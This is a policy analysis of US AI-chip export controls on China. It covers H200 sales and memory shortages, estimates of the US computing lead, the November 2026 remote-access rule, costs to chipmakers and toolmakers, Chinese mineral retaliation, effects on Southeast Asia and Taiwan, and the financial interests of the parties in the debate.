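Making 100,000 H200s for China could therefore delay 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion. For each H200 sold, American customers would lose

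0.75 × 4,500 ≈ 3,375 trillion operations per second,

or 1.7 times what China gains. If the memory would otherwise have gone into Microsoft's Maia 200, the loss would be almost 2.6 times China's gain.

These are upper limits, because they assume that memory output is fixed. If memory makers could supply half of the extra stacks from new production, the American loss would fall to 0.85 times China's gain. The United States loses more computing power than China gains only if at least 59% of the extra stacks (1 ÷ 1.7) would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

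In early 2026 that seemed likely. All three major memory makers had sold out of high-bandwidth memory for the year, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. Samsung planned to expand its output by nearly 50%, but mainly for next-generation memory. When Nvidia stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly moved the manufacturing capacity to its newer Rubin chips, which suggests that the two chips competed for capacity.

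Selling chips already in stock, unlike making new ones, uses no new memory. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made another 250,000 in early 2026. Selling one of these to China deprives American customers only if one of them would have bought it at the same price. The Institute for Progress found weak evidence that they would have. Sales of H100s and H200s outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, yet the rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Cloud companies were keeping their old chips busy but preferred to buy newer ones.

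Price could change that. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 in American online shops, though some large buyers paid as little as $17,000. A small American company might have wanted to buy at the Chinese price. Unlike outsiders, BIS can ask Nvidia for its private orders and prices.

### Which assumptions matter most

A simple version of the model shows how much each assumption matters:

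US lead = (US supply − loss per H200 × H200s sold) ÷ (Chinese production + H200s sold).

This estimate uses newer inputs than IFP's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Nvidia makes two-thirds of American AI computing capacity and three-quarters of the total stays in the United States, the US supply will be about 26 million. Chinese companies will make about 1.3 million, on the same assumptions as before. Without exports or smuggling, the US supply would therefore be about 20 times China's. IFP got a similar ratio, 21, although it expected lower production in both countries.

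The middle columns use 8-bit arithmetic. The last column multiplies the American supply by 2.4 for 4-bit arithmetic and raises Chinese production to 1.85 million. IFP assumed that Huawei's chips couldn't do 4-bit arithmetic, but the Ascend 950 can, at twice its 8-bit speed.

| H200s sold to China | US lead, no chips displaced | US lead, memory completely fixed | US lead, 4-bit, no chips displaced |
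|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| 880,000 (approved) | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| 2 million (reported orders, January 2026) | 7.9 | 6.8 | 16 |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 5.5 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 8 million | 2.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 |

The size of the lead depends most on how many chips are sold. Delivering all the approved chips would cut it by about 40%, and delivering all the requested ones would cut it by more than 70%. Changing the number format roughly doubles the lead, but sales still reduce it steeply. Scarce memory has little effect at the approved volume and becomes important only when sales reach several million chips.

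With these inputs, the lead falls to the bottom of IFP's range only if China buys about 8 million H200s, more than twice the number requested, and memory output can't grow at all. The lead shrinks faster with IFP's lower production figures, but IFP's lowest estimates still require very large sales.

Smuggling and renting already have an effect of similar size. If smugglers delivered 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, the lead without H200 sales would be about 15 instead of 20. Adding the 700,000 at the Johor and Batam sites would reduce it to about 10. A government that refuses H200 licences but tolerates smuggling and renting gives up a large part of the lead it hoped to protect.

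The calculation assumes that H200s add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips, which is reasonable while Huawei can sell everything it makes. It also counts only new chips. A large lead in computing power doesn't guarantee a large lead in model quality. In October, IFP estimated that the United States had about 16 times China's computing power for training, yet Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind.

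### What the November 2026 rule could change

ServerNews reported that, before the rule on remote access, IFP expected China's rented computing power to grow to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million. If the rule stopped half of that rented power and nothing replaced it, the total would be 16% lower, at 7.4 million.

ChinaTalk estimated that, as of the end of 2028, every tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay Chinese companies by a little over a month in reaching a given level of computing power for frontier training. Stopping about half would therefore delay them by six months. The delay in model quality would probably be shorter, since later developers can learn from earlier ones.

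The rule's effect depends largely on how BIS handles licences and the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance uses chips to recommend videos and also builds advanced AI models. If BIS accepted a broad claim to the exemption, much of the largest known block of rented capacity could continue as before.

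The politics are uncertain too. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive during the November scandal over diverted chips, and the board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from President Trump. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, considers a middle course more likely than strict enforcement or a purely transactional policy.

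Companies have already reacted. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent shortly before the rule appeared, after American officials objected. The data-centre company Damac gave up a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips, at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report summarised by Freedom Bunker. Tencent also expects to spend less on AI overall in 2027 than in 2026. SMIC can't expand quickly enough to fill all the new orders, so money moved to Chinese chips won't buy the same computing power at first.

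China could regain some of the lost capacity through other channels. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. Industry officials told Mint that small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new tenants. Smuggling would then rise as remote access fell, and China's total computing power might barely change.

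The licence decisions due around February 17, 2027 will give the first solid evidence of whether the rule is working. If BIS refuses most applications and American companies move into the Johor data centres, it probably is. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that serves ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. If BIS approves most applications or allows the exemption widely, little will have changed. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the chips were still there, and American cloud companies would need to report how much they rent to Chinese customers.

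Late model releases are weaker evidence, because delays in early 2027 could come from either the computing rule or the crackdown on distillation. Kyle Chan told Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, that in the near term the crackdown would affect some laboratories more than the computing rule would, as the rule matters most for large pre-training runs. Comparing companies would be more useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than some of their competitors. If their next large models fell behind while those of companies with more chips in China stayed on schedule, the rule would be a likely cause.

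## What chip controls cost the countries and companies that apply them

Countries that withhold chips from China lose sales and risk retaliation. They also give China, and countries they never meant to punish, a reason to find other suppliers.

### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia's clearest loss came in April 2025, when the US government suddenly required a licence to export its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and couldn't easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the next quarter, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia profit jumps to US$26b on record sales but shares fall* (2025), though Nvidia's total revenue that quarter still reached a record $46.7 billion.

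Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the lost opportunity much higher. In August 2025 he said that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia and that the market was growing by 50% a year, as Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reported. At that rate, it would be worth $75 billion in 2026. Nvidia's annual revenue is now about $460 billion, so full access to China would add roughly 16%. This estimate is generous because it comes from the seller and assumes that Nvidia could make all the extra chips.

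In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2% of its revenue. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

US controls no longer explain all the missing sales to China, because Beijing could keep H200s out even if Washington dropped every restriction on them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). They would be worth about $16 billion at the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly offered.

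### Lost revenue, research and the chip shortage

During a shortage, a chip that doesn't go to China usually goes to someone else. The main exception is a chip like the H20, which few customers outside China want. In November 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported that its GPUs for cloud companies were sold out. Its quarterly revenue then doubled within a year, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion, with very few sales to China.

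The shortage will end eventually, although the head of SK hynix has said that memory could stay scarce until 2030, according to CNAS. When chips are plentiful again, the loss of Chinese customers will cost Nvidia more, and by then many of those customers may have adapted their software to Huawei's chips.

Nvidia's recent accounts give little support to the argument that American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research. In the quarter to October 2025, its operating expenses, which include research, were $5.8 billion, up 36% from a year earlier, even though its sales to China had collapsed. In the nine months to October, it paid shareholders $37 billion through dividends and share buybacks, an average of $12.3 billion a quarter. That is more than twice its operating expenses for the October quarter, so Nvidia could afford more research without Chinese customers.

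### Equipment makers

Toolmakers depend on China more than Nvidia does. ASML made 23% of its equipment sales there in the third quarter of 2026, or about €1.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects China's share for the whole year to be around 20%, or roughly €6 billion. The Match Act would threaten part of these sales, since it covers immersion machines but not every older model.

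ASML could probably sell some of the machines elsewhere. It expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and its revenue rose 55% in a year while it became less dependent on China. This fits Khan and Flynn's forecast that toolmakers would find other buyers. But China buys only DUV machines, many customers elsewhere are waiting for EUV machines, and ASML can't quickly convert a production line from one type to the other.

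ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that losing access to its tools would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation" to build their own, though he thinks they have a very long way to go (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*, 2026). The first claim helps ASML argue against new controls, and the second reassures its investors.

Tokyo Electron has been even more exposed. It made more than 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2024, when Chinese fabs were stockpiling equipment. It also specialises in etching, deposition and coating tools. Chinese suppliers are catching up faster in etching and deposition than in lithography, so Tokyo Electron is more likely than ASML to lose customers permanently.

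### The New York Fed study

The best evidence on ordinary suppliers comes from Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Securing Technological Leadership*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They searched a commercial database for the American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists.

When BIS lists a Chinese company, its American suppliers need licences, while similar American companies with other Chinese customers don't. The economists compared these two groups from three years before a listing to three years after. They matched companies by industry and size, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the listing.

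The study measured the immediate effect through share prices, using 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% further than movements in the wider market would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Across all 156, that comes to about $130 billion, the study's headline figure.

| Outcome for affected US suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
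|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Employees | 6.6% lower |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | 50–75% more |
| New Chinese customers | 60–68% fewer |

The suppliers didn't replace the customers they lost. Three years later they had no more American customers than before, and no larger share of customers in allied countries. They had also dropped Chinese companies that BIS hadn't listed, perhaps because they feared those companies would pass goods on to listed ones. Banks lent the suppliers less and charged them higher interest rates.

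The $130 billion is a real loss, but it is a one-time fall in market value rather than a yearly cost. For comparison, Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion in a single day in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. The researchers left 17 of the 156 suppliers out of their main comparison because a later listing of the same customer had hurt those suppliers' share prices more than the first listing. This could make the harm look larger, although they report similar but less precise results with all the suppliers included.

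The study's findings apply less well to today's AI chips. Its company financial data end in 2022, before the AI chip shortage, and it covers restrictions on particular customers rather than on a whole country. Most of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and few had buyers queuing for their products as Nvidia does.

The economists also didn't measure research spending. They found that suppliers cut staff but not investment in buildings and equipment, and took this as a sign that the suppliers' long-term prospects hadn't changed much. Some of the lost jobs may have been in research, but the economists couldn't tell from their data. The study is therefore good evidence that controls reduce profits and employment, but weak evidence that they slow innovation.

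### Could Chinese software become the standard?

Huang's main strategic argument is that chip controls push Chinese programmers to improve Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Programmers prefer chips with good tools, and their work improves those tools for everyone else. Huang says China has about half of the world's AI researchers. If their work makes software run well on Chinese chips, other countries may buy those chips too. He wants US companies to sell in China so that American technology remains "the global standard". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a similar reason for allowing H200 sales.

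CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes Huang as saying in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He was describing new sales at the time. Over all of 2025, Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China, so foreign companies still supplied more than half.

Chinese developers also continue to use foreign chips that they already own, rent or have smuggled. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese-made chips supplied only about a third of these developers' computing power. Nvidia supplied most of the rest, so CUDA was still the natural choice for much of their work, but some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have begun to move away from it. These examples and market shares are only a rough guide to which software programmers use, because there is little public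 data on their choices.

Nvidia's argument depends on how hard it is for Chinese companies to switch from its chips. If switching is easy, they will do so as soon as Huawei can supply enough good chips, whatever they bought before. If it is hard, sales might tie them to CUDA for longer, but companies that now rent Nvidia chips will also be slow to switch. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch rather than directly in CUDA, which makes switching easier for them than for the specialists who tune a chip's software.

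CNAS rejects the claim that chip sales create lasting dependence. It argues that American chips would help China build a rival AI industry, which would later compete in other countries as Huawei did with 5G mobile networks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposes the sales. In January 2026 he wrote that they would boost China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

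Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so it has few chips to spare for setting a standard abroad. For now, people outside China who run Chinese open-weight models mostly do so on Nvidia hardware. The risk to Nvidia would grow if Chinese developers began tuning their models for Huawei's Ascend chips first and Huawei had enough of them to export.

### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory of how governments turn economic networks into weapons. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where most others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

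One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

The US foreign direct product rule turns American software and equipment into a chokepoint for foreign fabs. The November 2026 rule also gives Washington a better view of the industry by requiring sellers to collect records of who uses a foreign data centre.

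The theory implies that a government weakens its hub by using it, because countries that have been cut off, or fear they will be, start building ways around it. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on US export control lists did this by replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-US suppliers that already sold to these companies earned more after the listings, especially those from US allies, so much of the early way around the controls ran through those allies.

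China wanted to replace foreign suppliers anyway, so the loss from using a chokepoint depends on how much sooner China succeeds. Suppose China would need 20 years to replace a machine it could still buy, but 15 years if the sellers refused. Refusing would deny China the machine for 15 years and end the sellers' influence five years sooner. If the times were six years and three, refusing would deny China the machine for three years and end their influence three years sooner. On this reasoning, the case for withholding EUV machines is much stronger than for withholding tools that Chinese companies can soon make themselves. Anyone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive will also care more about the early years of denial than about influence lost later.

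### Chinese retaliation

China also controls key points in supply chains, especially for minerals. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, and gallium prices rose sharply. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals, antimony and some superhard materials to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's new chip controls that month.

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements. This was mainly a response to President Trump's tariffs, so it doesn't count as a cost of chip controls.

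The most serious escalation came in October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by listed organisations. China announced controls on more rare earths and on foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The controls on foreign products would have applied Chinese law to goods made in other countries, as the US foreign direct product rule does with US law. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

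Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. China suspended its newest controls and the United States suspended the BIS rule on affiliates, so in this case retaliation set back US export controls as well as trade.

| Chinese measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
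| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Not lifted by the 2025 truce |
| Wider rare-earth controls, including the 0.1% rule | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, describes the latest extension as a pause in measures aimed at the United States rather than an end to China's controls. The article reports that the wider trade truce expires on January 10. Washington has since announced plans for a 20% tariff on China.

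The November 2026 rule on remote access gave Beijing a new reason to retaliate. The next day, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China still extended the suspension of its minerals ban. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) links the decision to a summit between Trump and Xi and notes that it came hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang. China may be saving its response for the January negotiations, but new chip rules evidently don't always bring immediate retaliation.

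Beijing also weakens its position when it restricts minerals, because Western governments respond by paying for new refineries. But in November 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reported that none of the Western projects was likely to reach a large scale within a year. Until they do, China can impose serious costs on American manufacturers, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

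### Costs for other countries

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's national caps before companies had to comply with them. But by then the governments that would have faced caps, including allies such as Poland, knew that Washington might ration their chips.

The November 2026 rule covers fewer countries, but it is in force. When BIS reviews licence applications for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, it considers how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to The National Law Review (2026). A Brazilian company's chances of getting a licence therefore depend partly on its government's relations with Washington. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face limits on other kinds of chip and a lower status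 in the US export system.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls unite democracies. It singles out Brazil and Indonesia for a new licence requirement, though the EIU classes both as flawed democracies, the same category as the United States. The exemption for American companies also gives them an advantage over local competitors. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo by filing monthly reports, while a Brazilian rival has to wait for a licence.

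Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in two Malaysian companies tied to data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20%. YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, lost almost 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Some of this fall probably reflects the expected loss of Chinese tenants, which the rule was meant to cause. In Indonesia, a researcher quoted in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* expected investors to delay final decisions until the licence requirements were clearer.

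The affected governments have a new reason to look for suppliers outside American control, but they have few options. AMD's and Google's chips fall under the same US rules as Nvidia's. Huawei has few chips to spare, and BIS has warned that using them anywhere could break American law. Indonesia and Singapore have responded by asking Washington for talks. If Chinese companies can export large numbers of good AI chips by the 2030s, these countries will have a real alternative. How BIS treats their licence applications now may influence whether they take it.

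BIS has some grounds for concern, because much of the known smuggling and renting runs through Southeast Asia, and exempting the region would leave a large gap in the controls. The burden on honest buyers will be modest if BIS approves their applications quickly, but much heavier if they wait for months during a shortage.

### Taiwan

Some people fear that the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. They believe that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack, an idea the journalist Craig Addison popularised in 2001 as the "silicon shield". China needs the chips that TSMC makes, and a war would probably stop TSMC's fabs. If the United States stops China from buying those chips, China has less to lose from a war.

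The controls could also change how much a war that closed TSMC would hurt each side. The United States gets nearly all its new AI chips from Taiwan, while Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, so such a war could shrink the American lead in computing power. A Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind might see this as an advantage.

China would still lose a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Nearly half of its AI computing power comes from smuggled or rented chips, mostly made in Taiwan, and its companies can legally order many less-advanced chips from TSMC. Its own fabs also need foreign materials, parts and repairs, which would probably stop in a war. These losses would be small compared with the damage to the rest of its trade. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that such a war would cut China's output by about a sixth in the first year.

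There is also little evidence that chips deter war. China has claimed Taiwan since 1949 but did not invade in the decades before the island had an important chip industry. The US Navy and the difficulty of crossing the strait are enough to explain why. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises force if Taiwan secedes or if hopes of peaceful unification run out, and makes no exception for economic costs. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its valuable gas trade with Europe.

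Chips might protect Taiwan mainly by giving other countries a reason to defend it. Export controls don't remove that reason, since the United States and its allies still depend on TSMC. New fabs in Arizona could reduce that dependence, but most of TSMC's production will remain in Taiwan for years. The controls may slightly reduce what China would lose in a war, but they are unlikely to determine whether China starts one.

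### Who profits from each policy

Nvidia would gain billions of dollars from freer sales to China, so its estimates of the Chinese market and of the harm from controls need independent support, though its strategic arguments may still be right. Toolmakers such as ASML have a similar interest in selling. American toolmakers gain if Washington makes the allies adopt equally strict rules, because foreign competitors can then no longer take the business the American companies have lost.

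AI developers have interests on the other side. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories whose models are often cheaper, and it needs many chips. In November 2025 it agreed to use a gigawatt of Nvidia computing capacity. If fewer chips go to China, Anthropic's competitors there are weaker and more of the scarce supply is left for American buyers. Amodei presents his support for export controls as a matter of national security, but they also benefit his company.

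Research organisations also depend on funders. The CNAS paper on the chip shortage acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. CNAS says it keeps full control over its research.

The US government now has a financial interest as well. A 25% share of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed Chinese sales in one quarter would be about $600 million. The Chinese government condemns the controls, but Huawei profits from them because they keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.
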